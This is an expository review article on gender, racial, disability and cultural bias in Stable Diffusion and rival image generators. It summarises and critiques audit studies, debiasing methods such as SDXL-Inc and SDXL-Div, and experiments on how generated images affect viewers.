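### Do people write such prompts?

Critics can reply that hardly anyone needs "a photo of the face of a terrorist". Bianchi and colleagues partly agree. They consider a request for the face of a poor person harmful in itself, since no facial feature makes someone poor and any image would have to rely on an invented one. It is hard to say what an unbiased set of pictures would look like for words like "terrorist" and "poor".

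The objection is weaker for jobs. Users of the design service Canva had made 114 million images with Stable Diffusion by mid-2023, according to Bloomberg, and someone making a leaflet could easily want a picture of "a doctor". Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* that people seldom describe the appearance they want, so simple prompts show what a model produces when appearance is not specified.

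The gender balance of a model's portraits can change with the wording of the prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave et al., 2025) compares six models' portraits of five hospital jobs, using prompts that were either plain or had one added adjective. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew paramedics mostly as men when the adjective was "corporate", but 79% were women when it was "beautiful", although neither word mentions gender. An audit that uses one phrase per job can therefore establish a stereotype for that phrase, but the exact percentage may not apply to other wordings.

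### Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5

Vandewiele and colleagues provide the clearest figures for version 3.5, because they labelled all 15,000 images by hand. The table gives the percentage of men among the 100 images generated for each prompt. Qwen-Image comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Job | SD 3.5 Large, plain | SD 3.5 Large, "beautiful" | FLUX.1-dev, plain | Qwen-Image, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
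| Surgeon | 98 | 75 | 17 | 100 |
| Cardiologist | 99 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Hospital director | 99 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Paramedic | 79 | 21 | 4 | 100 |
| Nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 2% of the surgeons generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 were women, compared with 17% of surgeons in the United Kingdom. None of the six models generated a male nurse with any prompt wording. Results for five hospital jobs are weak evidence about other occupations, but for these jobs the newest Stable Diffusion is about as stereotyped as the versions from 2022.

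Stable Diffusion 3 Medium looks somewhat less skewed towards men than earlier versions in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Gupta and Brown generated 100 images of each of 20 occupations, using five phrasings. DeepFace labelled 77.0% of the people from version 1.5 as men, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from XL and 70.1% from 3 Medium. In the US workforce, men average about 50% across the same jobs.

The whole improvement from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3 Medium came from the ten jobs that mostly women do. The share of men in the portraits for those jobs fell from about 60% to 45%, with large changes for teachers and social workers. For the ten jobs that mostly men do, it stayed at about 95%, although women hold roughly a fifth of those jobs in the United States. The share of men among pilots rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions to 98%.

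The portraits of nurses show a problem with these levels. DeepFace labelled 42% of the nurses from 3 Medium as men, and 40% of those from XL. Vandewiele and colleagues looked at 500 nurses from XL and found no men. DeepFace is known to mistake generated women for men. If it recognised only 64% of women, a set of pictures without any men would appear 36% male, which is close to what it reported.

If DeepFace recognised 64% of women and 98% of men throughout, the true share of men would be about 66% for version 1.5 and 55% for 3 Medium. The paper's most surprising result, that men are the majority even in jobs mostly done by women, would no longer hold.

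However, Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by eye and found two errors, while a classifier that poor should have made about seven. Their prompts also differed, and "a nurse at work" may produce more men than a prompt for a portrait. The ranking of the versions is more reliable than the percentages, because a constant error would not change it. Counting the nurse images by hand would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

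### Rival generators

Some newer models have reversed the old gender pattern. FLUX.1-dev generated more women than men in four of the five hospital jobs. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), OpenAI's DALL·E 3 favoured women as chief executives, pilots and scientists, while the other three models favoured men. In *BAFIS* (2026), a test covering a wide range of occupations in English and German, DALL·E 3's images were split almost equally between women and men.

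Other models show the same pattern. Contreras tested 13 commercial generators with one image for each of 75 jobs. The generators drew men in 93.0% of images for male-dominated jobs, 22.5% for female-dominated jobs and 68.3% for mixed ones. FLUX1.1 pro, a commercial relative of FLUX.1-dev, drew only men for the 25 male-dominated jobs.

Amazon's Nova Canvas had the smallest gap, with 64% men for male-dominated jobs and 37.5% for female-dominated ones. Contreras, whose company sells tests of this kind, treats this result as evidence that developers can avoid the bias, because the gap was not statistically significant. With about 25 images in each group, however, even a 26-point gap can fall short of significance, so Nova Canvas may still follow the stereotype, but it clearly exaggerates it less than its rivals do.

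The commercial services mostly do not disclose how they achieve balance. Some may add words such as "female" or "Asian" to a user's prompt before the model processes it. This lack of disclosure already made the 2022 and 2023 studies hard to compare. Bianchi's team found a range of skin tones and genders when they asked DALL·E for occupations, but Luccioni's team found DALL·E 2 more skewed than Stable Diffusion. The two teams may have used different settings. Bianchi's team also found that the service still drew shabbier houses beside an African man than beside an American one, a kind of detail that correcting who appears in a job does not change.

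Racial bias has changed less than gender bias. Every model in *BAFIS* favoured white faces. Of the people FLUX.1-dev generated, 87% were white for English prompts and 94% for German ones, although the model was nearly balanced by gender in one of the two languages. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models, several of them derived from XL, and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but weak on racial diversity. Within the Stable Diffusion family, the white share of people in the 20 occupations rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in 3 Medium. There is no sign of a fall, although DeepFace's errors make the exact levels uncertain here too.

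The link between whiteness and attractiveness has also persisted. Alvero and colleagues specified race, sex and job in their prompts, then had software score each face for attractiveness, whereas Bianchi's team had asked for attractive people and looked at their race. Alvero and colleagues tested 27 generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. In all 27, faces from prompts with "White" scored higher on average than faces from prompts with "Black" on both of the main measures.

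Such software may score white faces higher regardless of how the images were made, and one of the two measures was trained only on ratings of Asian and white people. The researchers therefore used the same software to score photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces on the two measures was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images. A constant bias in the software cannot explain that increase, but a bias that is stronger for polished, synthetic-looking faces could explain some of it. The software's scores also agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

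## Stable Diffusion XL: professions, sameness within groups and effects on viewers

Tests of early versions mostly counted who appears in the images. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) did this for Stable Diffusion XL on a much larger scale in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They also measured how alike the model makes people of the same group look, and tested whether its images change what viewers believe about real people. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

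### Who appears as "a person"

The researchers generated 10,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a person". They detected the face in each image, converted it to a vector with a face-recognition network, and used a classifier trained on FairFace's photographs to assign it one of six races and one of two genders. The classifier labelled 65% of the people male. It labelled 47% white, 33% Black, 5% Indian, 3% Asian (East or Southeast Asian) and the remaining 12% Latino or Middle Eastern.

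The preprint's discussion describes the "vast majority" of XL's faces as white men. On these figures that cannot be correct, because white men and women together make up less than half of the images.

Which groups count as under-represented depends on the baseline. The population figures in the table are approximate.

| Group | XL's images of "a person" | Equal shares of six groups | United States | World |
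|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47% | 17% | 58% | 11% |
| Black | 33% | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| Asian and Indian together | 8% | 33% | 6% | 55% |

Black people are over-represented relative to all three baselines. White people are over-represented relative to two of them but under-represented relative to the US population. Asian and Indian people slightly exceed their share of the US population but appear at only about a seventh of their share of the world population.

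Results also depend on the model and the exact wording of the prompt. Ghosh and Caliskan saw light-skinned faces when they gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a similar prompt. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) analysed 1,344 images from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and found more women than men for "person" but fewer for "competent person". The size of such differences varied between the three services.

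AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier assigned the right race to 78% of FairFace's real faces and 88% of XL's generated ones. For the generated faces, the researchers prompted XL with "a photo of a Black", "a photo of a Middle Eastern" and so on, and counted a label as correct if it matched the prompt. If XL produces a stereotype for each word, these faces are easier to tell apart than real ones, and the 88% may overstate the classifier's accuracy.

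### Thirty-two professions

AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 close-up portraits for each of 32 professions. White people were the largest group in 21 of the 25 professions in the preprint's main chart, and in three of the other seven. In one of the 21, tailors, white people outnumbered Black people by only one image (3,152 to 3,151).

| Profession | White | Black | Middle Eastern | Asian | Women |
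|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV presenter | 91% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 66% |
| Dietitian | 88% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 93% |
| Accountant | 81% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Secretary | 78% | 9% | 2% | 3% | 96% |
| Nurse | 64% | 24% | 3% | 2% | 99% |
| Doctor | 62% | 6% | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Musician | 28% | 52% | 12% | 0% | 1% |
| Cleaner | 14% | 54% | 8% | 3% | 10% |
| Security guard | 7% | 88% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Sushi chef | 3% | 1% | 0% | 92% | 1% |

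AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that XL often depicts people in prestigious, well-paid professions as white. Its cleaners, janitors and security guards fit this pattern, since most were Black. But Black people were also the largest group among its musicians, soldiers and firefighters, and its salespeople and secretaries were mostly white. The model seems to have a separate racial stereotype for each job, which pay only partly predicts.

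Asian people were rare in almost every profession. They made up an average of 1.6% of the images in the 31 professions other than sushi chef. About two-thirds of all the Asian faces in the 320,000 portraits belonged to sushi chefs, so the overall total overstates how often Asian people appeared in the other professions.

The Asian shares also split in a way that the researchers do not explain. In ten of the 11 professions they set aside for a later test, the share was 0.02% or less, while in the 21 professions not set aside it was never below 0.6%. Such a clean split is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the researchers may have generated or labelled the two batches slightly differently. Comparisons across batches, such as between an accountant and a doctor, are therefore less reliable than comparisons within each batch.

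Men made up more than 90% of the portraits in 20 of the 32 professions, and women were the majority in only six. Among nurses, 99.3% were women. In the occupation studies, DeepFace labelled 40% of XL's nurses as men, but people who looked at such images found none. The 99.3% figure helps to settle this disagreement because it comes from a different classifier and is close to what people found.

### Terrorists, criminals and winners

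The researchers then generated 10,000 images for each of eight other words. White people were the largest group for "winner", "beautiful", "intelligent", "parent" and "sibling". Nearly all the people in the images for "beautiful" were women, and nearly all those in the images for "intelligent" were men. Middle Eastern people were the largest group for "terrorist", and none of the 10,000 images for that word showed a white person. Black people were the largest group for "criminal" and "poor".

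The six racial shares for each result add up to 100%, so their standard deviation limits the largest share to a certain range. White people must have made up about 86% of the images for "beautiful" and 81% for "winner", but only 45% to 62% for "intelligent". Middle Eastern people made up 67% to 73% of the images for "terrorist". For "poor", the Black share was just under half, although the preprint describes it as a majority.

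Bianchi and colleagues reported much the same for version 1.4, but from ten published images per description. The larger counts show that these associations persist in XL, whose developers changed the training data and the text encoders.

### How alike the faces are

Homogenisation means that a model makes members of one group look more alike than members of another. AlDahoul and colleagues measured it by generating 1,000 images for each race and using the face-recognition network's vectors to compute each face's average cosine similarity to the other 999. A higher average means less variety. Middle Eastern faces had the highest average, at 0.61, Latino faces averaged 0.54, and white faces had the lowest average of the six groups. The preprint plots the other groups' scores without stating their averages. An earlier version compared every pair among about 10,000 images per race and found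 almost identical results for the two groups it named.

The ranking could come partly from the measuring tool. The face-recognition network was trained largely on pictures of celebrities. If most of these were white, the network may have learned to pick up small differences between white faces and to overlook similar differences between other faces. Scoring real photographs of each group with the same network would show how much of the gap comes from XL. The balance of men and women also matters, because a set of almost all men would look more uniform than a mixed one, even if the men in both were equally varied.

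According to the abstract, XL draws "nearly all" Middle Eastern men as dark-skinned, bearded and wearing a traditional headdress. The researchers based this on looking at a random sample that they call very small. The similarity score cannot confirm it, because the program cropped each picture to the face and did not count beards or headdresses. The observation is still believable, because the sampled images of Iranians from Stable Diffusion 3 described in *OASIS Uncovers* all showed a man in a turban.

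Equal numbers would not fix this sameness, because representational bias depends only on a group's share of the images. It falls to zero when one image in six shows a Middle Eastern person, even if all of those images show the same bearded man. Increasing a group's share without changing how the model draws its members produces more copies of the stereotype. The researchers therefore built two remedies, one for unequal representation and one for sameness within groups.

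### SDXL-Inc and equal shares

The first remedy, SDXL-Inc, consists of 12 modified copies of XL, one for each combination of six races and two genders. To make the copy for Black women, for example, the researchers used XL to generate images of Black women in 21 professions. They then trained XL further on these images, with captions that named only the profession, so that the copy generated a Black woman when prompted for "a doctor".

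Retraining the whole model 12 times would be expensive. The researchers instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds a small correction:

$$W'=W+BA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$, which are narrow tables with far fewer numbers than $W$. When a user enters a prompt, the program picks one of the 12 corrections at random.

The method worked well on gender. Women's share of the images of doctors rose from 5% to 50%, and their share came close to half for professions and traits that the researchers had not used in training. Racial shares also became much more even. "Terrorist" remained the most uneven of the eight traits, but no racial group can have exceeded 40% of those images.

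Latino people are an exception. Each race's corrections produced about a sixth (16.7%) of the images, but the classifier labelled only 5.7% of the doctors Latino and 27.7% Middle Eastern. The Latino shortfall and the Middle Eastern excess are both 11 points, so the classifier probably labelled many of the people meant to be Latino as Middle Eastern. If it made the same mistake with ordinary XL images, some of the doctors and accountants listed as Middle Eastern in the earlier table are Latino.

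A more basic weakness of SDXL-Inc is that it chooses a race at random, regardless of the prompt. The Asian share of sushi chefs fell from 92% to 17%, which may suit a picture of a restaurant in Chicago but not one in Osaka. A prompt for a seventeenth-century samurai would raise the same problem, because the program would apply a correction for another race five times out of six. And since each choice covers the whole image, the members of a family or an office team would probably all look the same race.

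The corrections were also less reliable when prompts asked for more than a plain portrait. Across five harder prompts, the classifier's label matched the intended race in 76% of images on average. The rate was 87% for a person in front of the Eiffel Tower but 60% for a person with green hair and glasses. ITI-GEN, an earlier method that adds learned codes to the prompt, averaged 50%, but it may have been at a disadvantage because AlDahoul and colleagues retrained it for this comparison on only 25 photographs of each race.

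They also tested a simpler approach that leaves XL unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4 first checks whether the prompt names a gender, and whether it names a race, nationality or country. If either is missing, the program inserts a random choice into the prompt. This also greatly evened out the images, and it keeps the nationality in a prompt like "a Nigerian doctor". It would still change the sushi chef, because that prompt implies a group without naming one.

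### SDXL-Div and varied faces

The second remedy, SDXL-Div, is meant to make people of the same race look less alike. SDXL-Inc could not do this because it learned from XL's own pictures and would have copied their sameness. For SDXL-Div, the researchers labelled about 16,000 real photographs from Flickr by race with their classifier and trained XL further on them.

The average similarity of Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and that of Latino faces from 0.54 to 0.39. The other groups became more varied too. The same network scored both sets of images, so the drop also shows that it can distinguish between varied Middle Eastern faces. This weakens the objection that the network alone was responsible for their high similarity scores.

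However, some of the new variety may be false. The classifier misidentifies the race of about one in five real faces, so the photographs labelled "Middle Eastern" probably included people from other groups. A model trained on them would produce a wider range of faces partly by drawing people who are not Middle Eastern. Amateur photographs also differ in lighting and angle, which could lower the similarity scores even if the faces were no more varied. Asking people from the region whether the new images look like them would be a better test than a similarity score.

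### Six pictures and a question

To test the effect on viewers, AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered survey experiments. They used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit US residents whose first language was English. Each participant saw six generated images and answered questions about each one, such as the age and apparent race of the person shown, then gave a percentage in answer to a final question.

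| Subject | Stereotyped set | Varied set | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | One person of each race | What percentage in the US are white? |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women | What percentage in the US are men? |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Varying facial hair | What percentage have beards? |
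| Middle Eastern women | All with covered hair | Half with covered hair | What percentage wear head coverings? |

Half of the conditions described the images as AI-generated and the other half as an artist's work. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any images.

In all four experiments, people who saw the varied set gave lower percentages than those who saw no pictures. People who saw the stereotyped set gave higher percentages, and the increase was statistically significant in every experiment except the one about white chefs, dietitians and journalists. The preprint presents these results as box plots with significance levels and does not state the average shifts in percentage points, so it is hard to say how large the effect was in practice.

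Labelling the images as AI-made rather than an artist's work made no significant difference. If each condition had 135 people, the experiments would often have missed a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so the label could still have a modest effect. The comparison also leaves out photographs. People may discount drawings and AI images equally but give more weight to a picture they believe is real.

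AlDahoul and colleagues describe a lower percentage as less bias, but some of these questions have a correct answer. Most American accountants are women, so a lower estimate of the male share is more accurate. Most American dietitians are white, and someone who has just seen six dietitians of six different races might underestimate the white share.

The procedure probably also encouraged a strong response. Participants had to note the race or gender of six people in pictures and then immediately estimate how common that race or gender was. Some may have guessed the purpose, and others may have based their estimates on the six pictures because they did not know the real number. The experiment shows that a few images can shift an answer given moments later, but not that the shift would last until the next day or affect how the person treats a job applicant.

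Some of the stereotyped sets did not resemble what a user of XL would normally see. At the rates in the researchers' counts, six random accountants would all be men 56% of the time, and six random tailors 97% of the time. Six random chefs would all be white only 5% of the time, and would almost never include three women, as the experiment's set did, because only 18 of XL's 10,000 chefs were women.

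### Later experiments on viewers

Glickman and Sharot (2024) also measured the effect, in an experiment with 100 people reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They used images of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 85% of which showed white men. In each of 100 trials, participants first saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked who they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

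The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations, and a follow-up experiment gave a similar result. This is better evidence than the survey answers in one respect, because the second task used photographs of real people who had not appeared in the generated images. But the choices don't show how common participants thought white men were in a job, since someone who thinks they are only slightly more common among financial managers could reasonably choose them every time.

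Glickman and Sharot told participants that the images came from AI, and did not test a different label. They did test one in a separate task on judging facial expressions, where people picked up an AI system's bias less strongly when they believed it was another person. The label can therefore matter in some settings, even though AlDahoul and colleagues found no effect. Glickman and Sharot also note that nobody yet knows how long the change lasts.

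The largest experiments, published in 2025, used a different measure and found no harm from stereotyped images. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues showed 1,881 people images from XL in three studies. Most participants saw four images for each of 12 jobs, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed the expected gender. Afterwards, participants used two keys to sort words such as "she", "genius" and "friendly" as fast as they could. If people sorted faster when male words shared a key with words for brilliance, the researchers took this as a sign that they associated men with brilliance.

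Stereotyped images did not strengthen this association compared with pictures of neutral objects such as books. Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already too strong for a brief exposure to add much. Images showing equal numbers of men and women did not weaken it. Only images that reversed the stereotype in every case, such as four female physicists, weakened it, and they did so in the first two studies.

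These results are compatible with the survey experiments, because a quick sorting test and a considered estimate measure different things. Caution applies to both, because participants took the tests straight after seeing the images. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) also reports a benefit from images that go against stereotypes, based on three preregistered experiments on pictures in the media, with 1,800 participants.

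Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators held more sexist views. Repeated exposure could be the cause, but frequent users may also differ from other people in age, gender or interests. The researchers also asked how participants wanted image generators to show men and women at work. Most wanted either the real proportions or a more even balance. Fewer than 5% preferred the reversed images, which were the only kind that had reduced the association.

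## Non-binary, disabled and stigmatised people in generated images

Researchers learn little about how Stable Diffusion depicts non-binary, deaf or homeless people by counting the men, women and six or seven races in its images. Some have studied such groups by measuring skin colour in the images. Others have asked people from the group what is wrong with the images.

### Skin colour across 93 identities

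In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) used an earlier study's list of 93 stigmatised identities, including deafness, depression, lung cancer, homelessness, a criminal record, being Muslim and belonging to any of seven ethnic groups. For each identity, they generated 50 images with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, using prompts such as "photo of a person who has psoriasis". Every prompt specified a neutral background and daylight. For comparison, they also generated 50 images of "a person" with each version, without naming an identity.

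Many of the identities, such as being infertile or having been divorced, are not visible, so a model without stereotypes would draw the same range of people for them as for "a person".

Software located the skin in each picture and converted its colour to a scale called CIELAB, on which equal distances look about equally different to the human eye. The scale has three numbers: lightness $L^*$, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), $a^*$, from green to red, and $b^*$, from blue to yellow. The last two give the hue angle,

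$$h^*=\arctan\frac{b^*}{a^*}$$

which is low for reddish skin and high for yellowish skin. To measure variety, the researchers averaged the colours of all the images from one prompt, then used a standard formula for perceived colour difference, $\Delta E$, to compute how far each image lay from that average. Earlier research on faces found that people can hardly tell two skin tones apart when $\Delta E$ is 5 or less.

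| Average | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness, stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Lightness, "a person" | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Hue angle, stigmatised identities | 41.7° | 44.7° | 51.6° |
| Hue angle, "a person" | 48.1° | 47.0° | 55.0° |
| Colour difference, stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| Colour difference, "a person" | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

Wilson and colleagues report that XL's skin tones are 13.53% darker and 23.76% less red than those of "previous models", but both figures compare XL only with version 1.5. XL's tones are about 3.5% darker than those of version 2.1. The percentage for redness corresponds to a shift of ten degrees towards yellow, and is hard to interpret because the zero point of a hue angle is a convention.

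The researchers cite evidence that people with darker or yellower skin face more discrimination. They conclude that newer versions increasingly link stigmatised identities with stigmatised skin tones, although they call the move away from a light-skinned default encouraging.

The comparison images weaken the first conclusion. The images of "a person" darkened by 12.8% between 1.5 and XL, almost as much as those of stigmatised people, as the paper acknowledges. In every version, the average lightness of the two groups differs by at most 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce with only 50 images of "a person". Without the seven ethnic identities, the XL averages are 58.1 for stigmatised people and 58.3 for "a person". XL therefore draws people in general with darker skin than 1.5 did, but it doesn't draw stigmatised people as a whole any darker than others.

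A few identities stand out because XL's images of them are much darker than those from earlier versions. Its images for "working class or poor" had an average lightness of 38.1, down from 61.2 in version 1.5 and not far above the 32.7 for its images of Black people. This fits the count by AlDahoul's team, in which Black people were the largest group in XL's images for "poor". Taken together, images of the ethnic identities darkened by 21% between 1.5 and XL. For Black people, lightness fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to stronger stereotyping.

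They also found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL drew multiracial people with dark skin, defined as a lightness of 60 or less. They see this as an example of hypodescent, the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the more marginalised group. But skin in images of "a person" also averaged below 60 in both versions, so the result is weak evidence that the models treat multiracial people differently.

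### A narrower range of skin tones

The evidence that XL's images are less varied is stronger. In XL, 66.9% of the images of stigmatised people were within 5 units of their prompt's average colour, compared with 31.5% in version 1.5 and 29.9% in version 2.1. Most of XL's images for one identity would therefore look similar in skin tone.

The average colour difference again fell for both groups, by 44% for stigmatised identities and by 40% for "a person". Wilson and colleagues nevertheless argue that XL makes stigmatised people more uniform than others, because 64.8% of their images had a smaller colour difference than the average for "a person". (The abstract gives 60.29%, which is the figure for 2.1.) A share above half is not good evidence of this. A few unusual images pull up the average, so more than half of almost any set of images will fall below it, including the images of "a person".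 The averages in the table, 4.56 and 4.79, suggest a small difference at most.

The abstract also states that Stable Diffusion makes the skin tones of ethnic groups more uniform than those of other people. Compared with "a person", this is true in versions 1.5 and 2.1, but in XL the skin tones of the ethnic identities were slightly more varied (5.04).

Lighting may account for some of the narrowing. The researchers compared XL with three collections of real faces and found that its faces varied less in lightness than those in any of the three. XL's hues varied about half as much as those in two large collections, but 36% more than those in the Chicago Face Database. The Chicago set may vary little because its photographers used the same studio setting for everyone. This is likelier than Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that its small size is the reason, since a small sample does not generally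 have a smaller standard deviation. If XL follows the instruction "neutral background, daylight" more faithfully than 1.5, its skin tones would also vary less, even if the people were equally diverse.

### Nudity, flags and cartoon figures

The similarity scores in the 27-country test showed that images of non-binary people differed from images of "a person", but not how. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E mini, a smaller public model, with ten identity words. These included "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender. Six annotators described 984 images.

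Nudity appeared in 14% of the images for two-spirit prompts and 12% for trans prompts, significantly more often than for prompts such as "a woman" that did not mention trans status. Flags appeared in 18% of the images for "queer", and symbols or text in 28% of those for non-binary terms. Images of two-spirit people looked the least photorealistic, scoring 2.2 on a four-point scale compared with 2.7 for words such as "man" and "woman". They often showed two people, apparently because the models interpreted "two" literally, dressed in an approximation of traditional Indigenous clothing.

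These percentages combine all three models, so they are not rates for Stable Diffusion. But the researchers single it out for producing a lot of partial nudity in response to "transgender". Pornographic captions are a plausible cause, since Google's researchers found sexual topics alongside queer terms in LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also blacked out images for "transgender" more often than for any other identity. The blacked-out images included one of a "transgender man at a corporate event".

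Ungless and colleagues also surveyed 35 people who were not cisgender, meaning that they did not identify simply as the sex recorded at birth, and interviewed four of them. All had some knowledge of AI, 30 were white and nearly all lived in Western countries. The survey included an example from another generator rather than the annotated images, so it measured people's fears and wishes, not their opinion of Stable Diffusion's output. Thirty-three expected harm, especially in marketing, education and art.

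The respondents disliked most of the quick fixes. Making the model ignore words such as "transgender" would prevent offensive pictures by leaving trans people out of the images, and a warning label could suggest that trans people are offensive. Training on more images of non-cisgender people was by far the most popular of seven proposals, though some respondents worried about how to collect such images safely.

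### Wheelchairs, pity and the wrong equipment

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, Qadri and colleagues, 2024) drew on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that text-to-image models repeatedly reduced each disability to a stereotype. A follow-up paper, *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the earlier study identified 17 stereotypes, including unhappy people in wheelchairs, images that invite pity, superhero and horror-film styles, and assistive equipment drawn incorrectly or given more prominence than the person.

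A program that counts disabled people in generated images would miss most of these problems. It could record a picture of a lonely man in an unusable wheelchair as a success because he is visibly disabled.

After disabled people identified the wheelchair stereotype, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested it on a larger scale in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, generating 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL. Images of "a person with a disability" had an average CLIP similarity of 0.90 with images of a person with mobility impairment, but only 0.81 with images of a blind person and 0.82 with images of a deaf person. The difference was smaller for DALL·E 3 (0.84, 0.80 and 0.79).

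Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, extended the test to 17 models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and two sizes of 3.5. They generated 119,680 images and sorted them into ten clusters by appearance. Wheelchairs dominated two of the clusters, which together held about 73% of the images for "disabled" prompts, calculated from the published shares. They cite US figures showing that 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment, so fewer than half of disabled adults have impaired mobility, let alone use a wheelchair.

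Prompts for disabled people also produced older faces. Across the 17 models, older white women appeared 11 times as often for "disabled" as for prompts without a disability, while young white women appeared less than a third as often. This is partly because disability becomes more common with age. The ratio for older white women is also large because the models rarely generate them otherwise.

The evidence on sadness is less consistent. Tian and colleagues used software to describe the emotion of each person in XL's images of blind, deaf and mobility-impaired people. The software rated 61% of the people positive and none negative. Either XL draws these people more cheerfully than the models the 2024 focus groups discussed, or the software misses what disabled viewers notice. A smile does not rule out pity, since charity advertisements often show smiling people.

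Images of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder give a reason to distrust such software. It classified the overall mood as negative in 99% of XL's images and 88% of DALL·E 3's, but three people who compared pairs of images chose the DALL·E 3 image as more negative in 66 of 93 comparisons. The software's results also depended on the question, since it classified the person's own emotion as negative in under 3% of the same XL images. The human ratings are uncertain too, because the three raters agreed only modestly and the researchers did not seek out people with these conditions. Respondents in *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures*, some of whom had depression, found AI images more stereotyped than media images.

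When a prompt does not mention disability, disabled people may not appear at all. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* found none in the Stable Diffusion images it examined across several topics. About 16% of the world's people have a disability, so some people in generated images should be visibly disabled, although the right number is unclear because many disabilities are invisible.

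### An outsider's view of South Asia

Racial categories can also be too broad to reveal a mistake. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues ran focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. About half were academics, and others worked in museums or the arts. The researchers compiled 120 prompts from the participants' suggestions and ran each on two of four models: Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Google's Imagen and Parti. Each participant then reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts.

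Participants noticed errors that require local knowledge to recognise. Images for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, although the day celebrates Bengali. "Heer Ranjha", a love story set in rural Punjab, produced a man dressed like a north Indian monarch and no woman. In images of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore traditional dress and most wore prayer caps, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes. A classifier with a single category for "Indian" or "South Asian" faces would not have detected these errors.

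Other images were believable but one-sided. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E depicted daily life in Peshawar as dusty streets, and a Pakistani participant found the city's markets, frescoes and carved woodwork missing. An Indian participant compared such images to "tourist's photos". Qadri and colleagues call this an outsider's gaze and link it to a long history of Western pictures that present the region as poor, exotic and stuck in the past. The Oceania result in the 27-country test also reduced a region to some of its people, but there the problem was visible in skin tone.

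The outsider's perspective in these images can also be non-Western. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants complained that the models treated India as the whole of South Asia. A Dalit academic, from a group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, pointed out that images of Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but none of its songs or dances. When prompted for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the model drew upper-caste customs.

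### What a few dozen people can establish

Focus groups can discover a fault but can't measure how common it is. If a model made some mistake in 30% of its images, a set of four would contain at least one example 76% of the time, so a participant who saw the mistake couldn't tell whether it was typical. Qadri and colleagues accept this limit and present their study as a guide to what larger tests should look for. Ghosh and colleagues describe theirs as the largest study of how people experience Stable Diffusion's images, but even it had only 14 interviews to supplement its 133 online participants.

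Combining models makes it even harder to attribute a fault to Stable Diffusion. The evidence that Stable Diffusion XL shows disabled people in wheelchairs by default is strong, because Tian's team tested that model separately. The findings on South Asia mostly describe a group of models from 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated that study on Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5.

The choice of participants also affects which faults a study finds. Other Indian participants did not describe the stereotypes of Dalit people the way the Dalit academic did, and the Indian groups said less about India standing in for its neighbours. Ungless and colleagues interviewed no transgender women, although their annotation had found that the models often drew trans women with beards or muscular bodies. Some trans women look like this and may welcome such images, while others may find it insulting if every image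 shows trans women this way.

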